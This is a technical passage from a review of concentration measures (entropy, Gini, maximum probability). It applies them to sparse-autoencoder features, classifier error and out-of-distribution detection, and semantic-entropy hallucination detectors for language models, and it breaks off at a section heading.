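In real language models, the correct L0 is unknown. For autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, sparse probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where the cosine similarity began to rise steeply. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between tasks. In their tests, a lower L0 often made features easier for people to interpret, while a higher one improved reconstruction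 and reduced absorption. The minimum of the cosine similarity was broad and shallow in one Gemma layer, so the measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one.

A single average such as L0 may not be enough, because the right firing frequency differs from feature to feature and L0 constrains only the sum of these frequencies. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some features were firing too often and others too rarely.

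On the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*, raising L0 made features miss fewer occurrences of the concept they matched but also produced more false alarms. The best autoencoder design scored about 0.88 on F1, which combines both kinds of error. Simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels scored 0.97.

### Measuring a feature's effect on output tokens

Liu and Deng (2026) studied the third kind of sparsity in *Beyond Activation Patterns*. They applied the logit lens to each feature's decoder direction instead of an intermediate activation. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores.

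Liu and Deng compared 23 metrics of these scores on features from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B. Some metrics describe how similar the top tokens are in spelling or meaning. Others measure concentration, among them entropy, top-k mass (the top k scores as a fraction of all positive scores) and the Gini coefficient of the top scores. From the 23 they chose three that correlate only moderately, with average rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 in absolute value across layers:

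- similarity in spelling among the top ten tokens
- cosine similarity among the same tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model
- entropy of the top 100 scores

Liu and Deng computed entropy after a softmax, but the Gini coefficient and top-k mass on the raw scores. Their comparison of entropy with the Gini coefficient therefore applies the two measures to different lists of numbers. The next table shows how this can affect two features with three token scores each.

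| Measure | Scores (2, 1, 1) | Scores (12, 9, 9) | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy after softmax | 0.98 | 0.37 | second |
| Gini coefficient after softmax | 0.24 | 0.58 | second |
| Gini coefficient of raw scores | 0.17 | 0.07 | first |
| Top-1 mass of raw scores | 0.50 | 0.40 | first |

The two measures must agree when both are computed after the softmax, because the second feature's probabilities majorize the first's. The disagreement comes entirely from the softmax, which depends on the differences between scores, while the Gini coefficient of the raw scores depends on their ratios.

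When a feature's scores are close together, their entropy after a softmax is below its maximum by about half the variance of the scores. Entropy then ranks features by the absolute spread of their scores, while the Gini coefficient of the raw scores depends on the spread relative to the average. Liu and Deng encountered this case, since most entropies were close to the maximum before they normalised the features. A low correlation between their entropy and Gini metrics would therefore be weak evidence that the two measures capture different things.

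### Counts and trends

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if it passes a cut-off on all three metrics. Because the metrics vary continuously, with no gap where a cut-off would naturally go, Liu and Deng used the median of each metric at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and applied the same three values at every other layer. To test this choice, they moved all three cut-offs from the 25th percentile to the 75th. The table shows the average percentage of features that pass. "Output" refers to the analysis of the tokens a feature promotes, and "input" to a parallel analysis of the tokens that activate it.

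| Cut-off percentile | Gemma-2-2B, output | Gemma-2-9B, output | Llama-3.1-8B, output | Gemma-2-2B, input | Gemma-2-9B, input | Llama-3.1-8B, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 33.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| 75 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The share of semantic output features in Gemma-2-9B falls from 50.5 to 10.0 per cent. The finding that about a quarter of features are semantic therefore results largely from the choice of cut-off. At the layer used to set the cut-offs, half of the features pass each metric by definition. If the three metrics were independent, 12.5 per cent of features would pass all of them, and if they ranked features identically, 50 per cent would. Almost any set of features with moderately correlated metrics would give a figure between these two.

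The pattern across layers depends much less on the cut-off. In both Gemma models, semantic output features are common in early layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, their share rises from near zero to over 60 per cent in the last layer. The rank correlation of these patterns across the whole range of cut-offs is at least 0.953 in all three models.

A trend across layers can survive a change of cut-off that alters every count, because the trend only requires the layers to keep their order. Two layers always keep their order if one has a higher pass rate than the other at every cut-off. If their pass rates cross, the order depends on the cut-off, just as a ranking can depend on the measure when Lorenz curves cross. Suppose that half of one layer's features score 0.9 and half score 0.1, while all of another layer's features score 0.5. Raising the cut-off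 from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses their order, because the first layer's pass rate stays at 50 per cent while the second's falls from 100 per cent to zero.

For input features, the ranking of the models can change with the cut-off. At the loosest cut-off, Gemma-2-2B has almost four times Llama's share of semantic input features, but at the strictest its share is smaller than Llama's. The two Gemma models also switch order. Within Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation of the input pattern across layers drops as low as 0.720, so a trend needs its own check at several cut-offs.

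Varying the cut-offs changes only how strict the definition is, so it does not show whether the trend would hold if the Gini coefficient or top-k mass replaced entropy. Liu and Deng also asked a language model whether each feature's top five tokens shared one coherent meaning, and its answers agreed closely with their classification (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.83). But the model was given only the tokens, not their scores, so it could not assess concentration. The sample also left out the features that are hardest to classify, those that passed one or two of the three metrics.

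An intervention gives stronger support for the semantic group as a whole. Removing a semantic feature typically changed the score of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for a non-semantic feature of similar size. Rerunning the classification with each concentration measure, all computed after the same softmax, would show how much the choice of entropy matters.

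Comparisons between models also depend on whether one reports the share or the number of features. At the median cut-off, Gemma-2-9B has a larger share of semantic output features than Llama. But Llama has more of them per layer, about 6,800 on average compared with about 4,200, because its autoencoders have 32,768 features per layer and Gemma's have 16,384.

Dictionary size may also affect a related count of features that focus a model's attention. Liu and Deng simulated how an attention head would distribute its attention if every feature in the dictionary were available to attend to. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten largest attention weights added up to more than 0.95. About 54 per cent of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10 per cent in Llama are specialists. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the figures to 80 and 29 per cent. Gemma has the larger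 share at every threshold they tried, but the ratio between the two models falls from more than five to less than three.

Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's larger dictionary explains part of the gap, because it may split one concept among several features. Such splitting can lower a top-k share. If a feature attends evenly to ten others, its top-10 share is 1. If each of those ten splits into two features that each receive half of its attention, the share falls to 0.5, and the attending feature no longer counts as a specialist, although it attends to the same concepts.

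## Error and novelty detectors for classifiers

A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and many systems use the concentration of these probabilities as a sign of whether to trust the answer. These uncertainty scores serve two tasks. In misclassification detection, the score should flag inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In out-of-distribution detection, it should flag inputs that differ in kind from the training data, such as a photo of a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles, where any answer is wrong because no class fits.

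With two classes, every concentration measure ranks inputs alike, so the choice of measure only matters from three classes upwards.

### Grading a score by its ranking

A detector needs a score that ranks inputs well, since the user can then set the cut-off anywhere. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the same measure as the AUC in the Entropy-Lens tests, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

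AUROC depends only on the order of the inputs, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Gini impurity, the Rényi entropy of order 2 and the effective number of order 2 therefore always get the same AUROC. (Some fields use the name "Gini coefficient" for 2 × AUROC − 1. Like the economists' coefficient, it is twice the area between a curve and the diagonal, but the curve is the ROC curve instead of the Lorenz curve, so it grades a detector and does not measure the concentration of a prediction.)

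Another way to grade a score is to let the classifier abstain on its least certain inputs. Coverage is the fraction of inputs it still answers, and risk is its error rate on those. The area under the curve of risk against coverage, or AURC, is lower for a better detector, but it also depends on the classifier's accuracy. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) illustrates this with two invented classifiers for share prices. Classifier A is right 95 per cent of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 on everything. Classifier B is right 40 per cent of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. B has the higher AUROC (1 against 0.5), but A has the better, lower AURC (0.05 against 0.23).

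The two risk-coverage curves cross at a coverage of about 42 per cent. Below that, B makes fewer errors, and above it A does. As with Lorenz curves, a single number can't settle the comparison when the curves cross. Galil and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. An EfficientNet-V2 classifier had better accuracy and AURC than a small vision transformer, but its accuracy didn't exceed 95 per cent at any coverage. The transformer's accuracy was above 95 per cent at every coverage below 50 per cent.

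A newer metric, AUGRC, replaces the error rate among answered inputs with the fraction of all inputs that the classifier both answers and gets wrong. If a fraction e of all inputs are failures, then

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

For one classifier on one set of inputs, the error rate e is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC rank scores identically. Since e(1 − e) is at most one quarter, a difference of 0.001 in AUGRC means a difference of at least 0.4 percentage points in AUROC.

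### Measures as expected losses

Each common measure of uncertainty equals the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve under some scoring rule. Suppose an input belongs to class i with probability pᵢ and the forecaster announces probabilities qᵢ.

| Loss | Penalty | Best forecast | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 if the chosen class is wrong, otherwise 0 | the most probable class | 1 − largest pᵢ |
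| Brier score | Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others | q = p | 1 − Σ pᵢ² (Gini impurity) |
| Log loss | −ln of the probability announced for the true class | q = p | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ (Shannon entropy) |

The error row is immediate, because choosing class i is wrong with probability 1 − pᵢ. For the Brier score, averaging over the possible classes gives

1 − Σ pᵢ² + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

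and the last sum vanishes when q equals p. For log loss, the average exceeds the entropy by Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is never negative and also vanishes when q equals p.

The Gini coefficient is also relevant to these detectors, although it rarely appears under that name. Suppose the loss is the number of guesses needed to name the right class. The best strategy is to guess in order of decreasing probability, and the average number of guesses is then the sum of k times the k-th largest probability, which is called guessing entropy. For a prediction over n classes with Gini coefficient G, it equals (n + 1 − nG)/2, so it ranks predictions exactly as the Gini coefficient does. Patterns A and B from the start, read as predictions over five classes, both need two guesses on average, so their Gini coefficients are equal.

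For a classifier, the loss can guide the choice of concentration measure, as the welfare function does in Atkinson's work. Someone who knows which mistakes do more harm has a reason to pick one measure over another.

### Chow's rejection rule

For catching errors, the loss is the error itself. Suppose the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among all inputs that receive the probabilities p, a fraction pᵢ belong to class i. The chance of error on such an input is one minus the largest probability. Now suppose a reviewer can check a fixed number of inputs. Replacing an input on the reviewer's list with one that has a higher chance of error reduces the expected number of missed errors, so the best list consists of the inputs with the smallest maximum probability. This is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. If the loss from a rejection is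 a fraction r of the loss from an error, the classifier should abstain whenever one minus the largest probability exceeds r.

Other measures can do much worse, as two predictions over 100 classes show. Prediction P gives one class a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other 99. Prediction Q gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each.

| Measure | P | Q | Flagged first |
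|---|---|---|---|
| One minus largest probability | 0.10 | 0.50 | Q |
| Gini impurity | 0.19 | 0.50 | Q |
| Shannon entropy | 0.78 | 0.69 | P |
| Guessing entropy | 6.0 | 1.5 | P |

Assume that half of all inputs look like P, half look like Q, and the reviewer can check half of them. The classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of the unchecked inputs if the reviewer follows Chow's rule, and on 50 per cent if the reviewer checks the inputs with the highest entropy. Entropy correctly ranks P as worse for log loss, but the reviewer wants to catch errors.

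Gini impurity is a much closer substitute for the largest probability than entropy is. If the largest probability is 0.9, the impurity is between 0.18 and 0.19, however the classifier divides the remainder. With 100 classes, the entropy for the same largest probability can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.78 nats. Around this level of confidence, Gini impurity and the largest probability can rank two predictions in different orders only if the predictions' largest probabilities are within about 0.006 of each other.

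Another measure of a classifier's probabilities can beat the maximum probability only if the probabilities are miscalibrated or the aim is something other than catching errors. This limit does not apply to scores that use more than the probabilities, because two inputs with identical probabilities may still differ in some internal feature that predicts mistakes.

Out-of-distribution detection is a different problem, because calibration on familiar inputs doesn't limit what a classifier does with a photo from outside its classes. It may give that photo a probability of 0.99 for "cat". Softmax also discards information that might have helped. The raw class scores, or logits, (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) produce the same probabilities, so no concentration measure computed from those probabilities can distinguish them, but a detector that uses the logits can.

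### Repairing calibration can reorder inputs

The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T fitted on held-out data. As with attention weights, this is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they sum to 1. It never changes the predicted class, but with three or more classes it can change which of two inputs has the larger maximum probability.

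Temperature scaling can change which of two predictions has the higher maximum probability. The maximum of (0.65, 0.35) is higher than that of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), but with T = 1/2 the maxima become 0.78 and 0.90. At temperatures below 1, one large competing probability lowers the score more than several small ones with the same total. Temperatures above 1 give the small ones more influence. As T approaches zero, the ranking depends only on the ratio between the two largest probabilities. The maximum probability after temperature scaling is therefore a family of scores with a parameter, like the Hill numbers.

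Galil and colleagues studied 484 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, and found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC but lowered it for some models. The models that improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1. In these models, one strong competing class was probably a worse sign than several weak ones. Comparing maximum probability with entropy could therefore give different results before and after scaling, even on the same network.

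### From the maximum probability to learned distances

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum probability in 2017 as a simple baseline for detecting both errors and novel inputs, and researchers have mostly designed later scores to outperform it.

DOCTOR (Federica Granese and colleagues, 2021) uses the sum of squared probabilities. One minus this sum is the error rate the classifier would have if it picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities instead of choosing the most likely class. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) calls this error rate the Gini coefficient, but the formula it gives is Gini impurity. Given the bounds above, DOCTOR should rank confident predictions almost exactly as the baseline does.

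GEN, short for generalised entropy, dates from 2023 and aims at out-of-distribution inputs. It adds up

(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))^γ

over the M most probable classes, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and all classes included, this would be Gini impurity. A small γ gives unlikely classes a great deal of weight. At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.87, and one with a probability of only 0.001 still contributes 0.50.

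Keeping only the top M classes helps numerical stability when there are many classes, but it can violate the transfer principle. With γ = 0.1 and M = 10, a prediction spread evenly over ten classes scores 7.9 and one spread evenly over 100 classes scores 6.3. GEN therefore ranks the second prediction as more certain, although it is the most uncertain prediction possible over 100 classes.

Dadalto and colleagues object to all these scores on the ground that they ignore which classes share the probability. A symmetric measure gives the same value to 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" as to 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck". If the classifier often confuses cats with dogs but hardly ever with trucks, the first prediction deserves more suspicion. Their score, REL-U, is

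Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is a distance between classes i and j. With distances of 1 for cat and dog and 0.2 for cat and truck, the two predictions score 0.42 and 0.08. If every distance between different classes is 1, the score reduces to Gini impurity.

The statistician C. R. Rao introduced this formula in 1982 as a measure of diversity. When the distances run from 0 to 1, it ranks distributions in the same order as Leinster and Cobbold's similarity-sensitive diversity of order 2, with similarity equal to one minus distance. REL-U differs because it learns the distances from examples of right and wrong predictions. For each pair of classes, it averages the product pᵢpⱼ separately over the wrong predictions and the right ones, takes a weighted difference of the two averages, and replaces negative results with zero. Two classes are far apart if the classifier tends to split probability between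 them when it is wrong.

If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, this information would not help detect errors, because the chance of error would be 0.3 for both cat predictions. Any gain from REL-U must therefore come from miscalibration. Dadalto and colleagues also criticize symmetric measures for giving very low values to overconfident mistakes, but REL-U has the same problem, because it can never exceed the largest distance times the Gini impurity, which falls to zero as a prediction approaches certainty.

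REL-U was tested on 20 combinations of two architectures, two image datasets and five training methods. Each detector was set to accept 95 per cent of the correct predictions, then judged by how many wrong ones it also accepted. REL-U did best in 11 of the 20 cases. By AUROC, however, the methods were about equal, so REL-U's advantage depends on using that cut-off. REL-U also needs hundreds or thousands of extra labelled examples, which may account for part of its advantage.

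### A comparison of 22 scores

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores. Eleven of them read the network's output, and the other eleven read the features in its last layer before the output. The output scores include six concentration measures:

- the maximum probability
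- Shannon entropy
- the Rényi entropy of order 2, which ranks inputs as DOCTOR's sum of squares does
- a Rényi entropy of an order between 0 and 1, limited to the top M classes
- GEN
- guessing entropy, which is the Gini coefficient in another scale

The two main architectures were VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The four training datasets had between 10 and 200 classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training images, measured with CLIP, a model that links images to text. They ranked the scores in each setting and identified the "top clique", a group that includes the best score and has no statistically significant differences between its members.

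For misclassification, the top cliques consisted mainly of scores based on the output probabilities. GEN and the maximum probability led on both architectures, which fits Chow's rule. In one run on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, AUGRC (given in thousandths from here on, lower is better) was 4.62 for GEN, 4.74 for the maximum probability and 5.48 for the better of two feature scores. The gap between the two concentration measures was about a sixth of the gap between the maximum probability and the feature score.

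GEN also had the better average rank over 15 runs, 1.67 compared with 3.07 for the maximum probability. That difference is about two standard errors, just enough to pass the test without a correction for the 15 pairs of scores compared. It may not come from the measures alone, because the two scores were not always computed from the same network. For each score, the researchers used performance on validation data to choose between networks trained with and without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. With one of the three training methods, they chose networks without dropout for GEN and with dropout for the maximum probability.

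### Unfamiliar inputs

Other scores did best on unfamiliar inputs. On VGG-13, the best scores in the near group were the largest logit and the energy score, a smooth version of the largest logit that combines the logits of all the classes. In the far group, scores based on the direction of the feature vector did best. On the vision transformer, many of the best scores measured how poorly the main directions of variation in the training data could reconstruct an input's features.

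An appendix works through one case in full, so the measures can be compared on a single network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images are photographs of scenes. The table leaves out ten of the 22 scores.

| Score | Reads | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| CTM | features | 175.89 |
| NNGuide | features and logits | 175.92 |
| Largest logit | logits | 178.71 |
| Shannon entropy | probabilities | 178.81 |
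| Energy | logits | 179.06 |
| Guessing entropy | probabilities | 179.33 |
| Rényi entropy, order 2 | probabilities | 179.60 |
| Maximum probability | probabilities | 180.18 |
| GEN | probabilities | 182.91 |
| Rényi entropy, order below 1 | probabilities | 183.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance | features | 185.63 |
| Residual | features | 213.94 |

CTM, the best score, is the cosine similarity between an input's features and the weights of the closest class. Shannon entropy is 2.92 points lower. The six concentration measures differ by up to 4.95 points, which is more than that gap and corresponds to at least 2 percentage points of AUROC.

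Most of that span comes from GEN and the low-order Rényi entropy. Shannon entropy, the order-2 entropy and the maximum probability lie within 1.37 points of one another. Their results improve as the order falls from infinity (maximum probability) to 2 to 1 (Shannon entropy), but an order below 1 gives the worst result of the six. The low order could explain this, but so could using only the top M classes, which GEN also does. Recomputing both scores over all 100 classes would distinguish the two explanations.

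The choice among feature scores matters far more than the choice among concentration measures. The eleven feature scores differ by up to 38 points, and only four of them beat Shannon entropy. Switching from entropy to the residual score would lose 35 points, twelve times what switching to CTM would gain. These figures come from one network and one set of unfamiliar images, with no repeated runs.

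Another experiment in the appendices gives similar evidence about which measures behave alike. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replaced each feature vector with its projection onto the main directions of variation in the training data, then recomputed the scores. On the vision transformers, this lowered the average AUGRC by between 0.50 and 0.64 points for five of the six measures. It raised the average by 3.59 points for the low-order Rényi entropy, though this increase was just short of statistical significance.

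The ranking of the measures does not hold for larger networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested 47 ImageNet classifiers and computed each score's regret, which is its AUGRC minus that of the best of 21 scores for the same network and dataset. On the two near datasets, Shannon entropy had the lowest average regret of any single score, 2.80, while CTM had 14.93. For the 16 ResNet-50 networks, the low-order Rényi entropy had the lowest regret on these datasets, although it was the worst of the six measures in the table above. For the eight ViT-B/16 transformers, a feature score had the lowest regret.

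Among 40 smaller fine-tuned transformers, guessing entropy had the lowest average regret in the near group, at 5.85, compared with at least 6.26 for the maximum probability. This is rare evidence in favour of the Gini coefficient, but the researchers picked the winners of these comparisons in hindsight, which makes the winning scores look better than they should.

The grading metric affects the results less than the network does. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier regraded 20 of the scores by the fraction of unfamiliar inputs that pass when 95 per cent of familiar ones do. The score that ranked best under AUGRC stayed in the top clique in 83 per cent of the 48 settings. The cliques also grew from 2.5 to 4.1 members on average, so using a single cut-off mostly produces more ties.

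They also tried to predict which scores would suit a network from the geometry of its features, such as how tightly each class clusters. They trained a predictor on VGG-13 networks and used it to shortlist scores for each ResNet-18. For feature scores in the near group, the best score on the shortlist had an average regret of 1.76, compared with 8.59 for a random shortlist of the same size. For output scores the figures were 2.41 and 2.43, so the geometry gave no useful guidance there.

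## Hallucination detectors that compare sampled answers

A language model that writes free-form answers has no fixed list of classes whose probabilities a detector could read. It does assign a probability to every token, but those probabilities reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as the answer. For example, a model might put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but split it between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed measuring how concentrated the probability is over meanings instead. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues used this measure, semantic entropy, to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or invented.

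The calculation has three steps, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten, with random sampling switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, according to a separate model trained to judge entailment.
3. Compute the Shannon entropy of the groups' shares.

The detector then flags questions with high entropy. A group's share can be either the total probability the model gave to the group's answers or the fraction of sampled answers in the group. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods give nearly the same shares on average, so the examples below count answers.

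No version of these detectors can catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Ten identical false answers form one group, so every concentration measure has the value that indicates complete certainty.

### Ten answers to two questions

Suppose ten answers to question A fall into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1, and ten answers to question B fall into two groups of 5.

| Measure | A | B | More uncertain |
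|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 4 | 2 | A |
| Shannon entropy | 0.94 | 0.69 | A |
| Guessing entropy | 1.6 | 1.5 | A |
| Gini impurity | 0.48 | 0.50 | B |
| Largest share | 0.7 | 0.5 | B |

Neither list of shares majorizes the other, and their Hill numbers cross near order 1.8. A monitor that flags entropy above 0.8 flags A but not B.

That is the wrong decision for a system that gives the user the most common answer. If each answer's share of the samples matches its chance of being right, the most common answer is wrong 30 per cent of the time for A and 50 per cent for B, so Chow's rule flags B first. B is also slightly worse for a company that wants all customers to get the same reply to the same question, because its Gini impurity, here the chance that two fresh replies differ in meaning, is higher.

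Flagging A makes sense if a reviewer has to look up every candidate answer, because A has four and B has two. It may also suit a developer looking for questions on which the model makes things up, because answers that appear only once suggest invention. An even split can come from an ambiguous question with two good answers.

Ten answers per question is a small sample for any of these purposes. The largest share has a standard error of about 0.15, so the gap between 0.7 and 0.5 could easily be chance.

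With five answers or fewer per question, the choice of measure can't reverse a ranking. Five answers can be grouped as 5, 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, and so on down to five single answers, and each grouping majorizes the next. With six answers, different measures can rank 4+1+1 and 3+3 in opposite orders.

### Meanings that the sample misses

A small sample misses rare meanings, just as a field survey misses rare species, so the entropy calculated from the observed groups is too low on average. Suppose a model has five possible meanings with frequencies in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3 : 1/4 : 1/5. The rarest has a share of 9 per cent, and a sample of ten answers misses it 40 per cent of the time.

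McCabe and colleagues borrowed a correction from ecology. If n answers form k groups, and f₁ of these groups contain a single answer, the Good-Turing estimate of the coverage is

c = 1 − f₁/n

Many single answers suggest that more meanings remain unseen. Dividing k by c estimates the total number of meanings, which is 5.7 for A and 2 for B. (Strictly, c estimates the combined probability of the meanings already seen, so the division is exact only if all meanings are equally common.) Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen's corrected entropy uses the same coverage:

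−Σ c pᵢ ln(c pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − c pᵢ)^n)

The estimator multiplies every observed share by c, then divides each term in the entropy sum by the probability that a meaning with that adjusted share would appear in the sample. This gives an entropy of 1.43 instead of 0.94 for A, while B stays at 0.69.

The correction therefore triples the gap between A and B, but it does not settle which is more uncertain. The unbiased estimate of Gini impurity multiplies both values by 10/9, giving 0.53 for A and 0.56 for B, so B is still more uncertain at order 2.

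McCabe and colleagues measured the bias by treating the entropy of 100 answers as the true value and estimating it from ten. They tested five models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on four question datasets. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, plain semantic entropy had a mean squared error between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. A typical error was thus about 1.3 nats, more than the threshold of 0.8 in the example. The Chao-Shen correction reduced the mean squared error to between 0.96 and 1.31, and the researchers' own "hybrid" version reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

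The Chao-Shen correction can also overestimate entropy. For three questions, Gemma-3-12B gave only two meanings in 100 answers, and the rare one happened to appear among the first ten. Ten answers split 9 to 1 have a plain entropy of 0.33 and a Chao-Shen entropy of 0.53, but if the rare meaning accounts for one answer in 100, the entropy is only 0.06.

### Better estimates and better detection

McCabe and colleagues then tested how well eleven scores detect wrong answers. They compared the scores in pairs by AUROC on each model and dataset, and combined the results into an overall ranking.

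| Score | Rank (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|
| Graded count of meanings | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count of meanings | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy, without grouping | 3–4 |
| Hybrid semantic entropy | 4–5 |
| Semantic nearest neighbour entropy | 6 |
| Observed number of groups | 7–11 |
| Good-Turing number of meanings | 7–11 |
| Plain semantic entropy | 7–11 |
| Chao-Shen semantic entropy | 7–11 |
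| Semantic entropy weighted by probability | 7–11 |

The test could not distinguish the observed number of groups, which has order 0, from plain semantic entropy, which has order 1. Correcting for unseen meanings did not help by itself either. The Good-Turing and Chao-Shen scores stayed in the bottom group, although Chao-Shen estimated entropy more accurately than the plain version. The hybrid scores, which add the graded count to the ecologists' formulas, did better. The graded count was among the best scores on its own, so most of the improvement in detection seems to come from grading how similar the answers are.

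Grouping answers by meaning may also matter less than its inventors hoped, since predictive entropy, which treats every different wording as a different answer, ranked above plain semantic entropy here. The ranks do not measure the size of any of these gaps.

### Grading similarity instead of grouping

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision on whether each pair of answers means the same thing, and one mistake can change the monitor's result. If one of A's three single answers means the same as the seven that were grouped together, the correct groups are 8, 1 and 1, and entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.64, below the monitor's threshold. On questions with several possible answers, the entailment model that McCabe and colleagues used matched a human's judgement on about 85 per cent of pairs.

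The graded count, which Zhen Lin and colleagues proposed, avoids this decision. It treats the answers as a network in which the link between two answers is the average of their two entailment probabilities, then computes

Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian matrix. If every entailment probability is 0 or 1 and the groups are consistent, the result is the number of groups. For two answers linked by a probability s, it is 2/(1 + s), so two answers with a link of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings. When no eigenvalue exceeds 1 and each answer fully entails itself, the formula equals Leinster and Cobbold's similarity-sensitive diversity of order 0.

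Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, compare answers using the language model's activations instead of an entailment model. They take the middle-layer activation vector at the last token of each of ten answers and put the ten vectors side by side in a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how far the vectors extend in each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their total gives its share, and the effective rank is the exponential of the shares' entropy. It is a Hill number of order 1, with directions in place of species.

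Effective rank gives more weight to small groups than semantic entropy does. Suppose that answers with the same meaning had identical vectors of length 1, and answers with different meanings had perpendicular ones. The singular values would then be the square roots of the group sizes. For A these are 2.65, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 3.6, compared with 2.6 for the exponential of semantic entropy. B scores 2 on both. A detector that avoids hard groups therefore still depends on the choice of measure, and effective rank puts A further above B than entropy does.

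Wang and colleagues tested three models on four datasets, and effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. The margins were small. Averaged over datasets, its AUROC was 0.764, 0.755 and 0.777 for the three models, compared with 0.759, 0.747 and 0.775 for plain semantic entropy.

A third alternative keeps the groups but replaces their counts with probabilities from the model. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a method called Self-Assessment, which gives the model the groups as options in a multiple-choice question and reads the probability of each choice. Any concentration measure can be applied to these probabilities, just as it can to a classifier's class probabilities.

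### Semantic entropy of order 2

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, replaced Shannon entropy with the Rényi entropy of order 2. Before computing it, they used a tensor-network technique from quantum physics to estimate how sensitive each answer's probability is to small disturbances, and moved the unstable probabilities towards one half. They report that the adjusted order-2 score consistently outperformed plain semantic entropy and four other baselines in 116 experiments with eight models and four datasets.

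That comparison changes both the entropy's order and the probabilities. When only the order changes, Shannon entropy has a slightly better AUROC, according to an appendix. Vipulanandan and colleagues keep order 2 for convenience, because their physical model needs a sum of squares, rather than because it improves detection.

Their worked example shows how easy it is to confuse the two changes. They asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered "Saudi Arabia" five times and named five other countries once each. The next table gives the entropies in nats, recomputed from their published shares.

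| Measure | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Rényi entropy, order 2 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Vipulanandan and colleagues compare Shannon entropy before the adjustment (0.52) with order-2 entropy after it (0.30), and attribute the fall to the adjustment. But the fall comes entirely from the change of order. The adjustment lowers Saudi Arabia's share from 0.89 to 0.86, which raises entropy at both orders.

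### Orders from 1/4 to infinity

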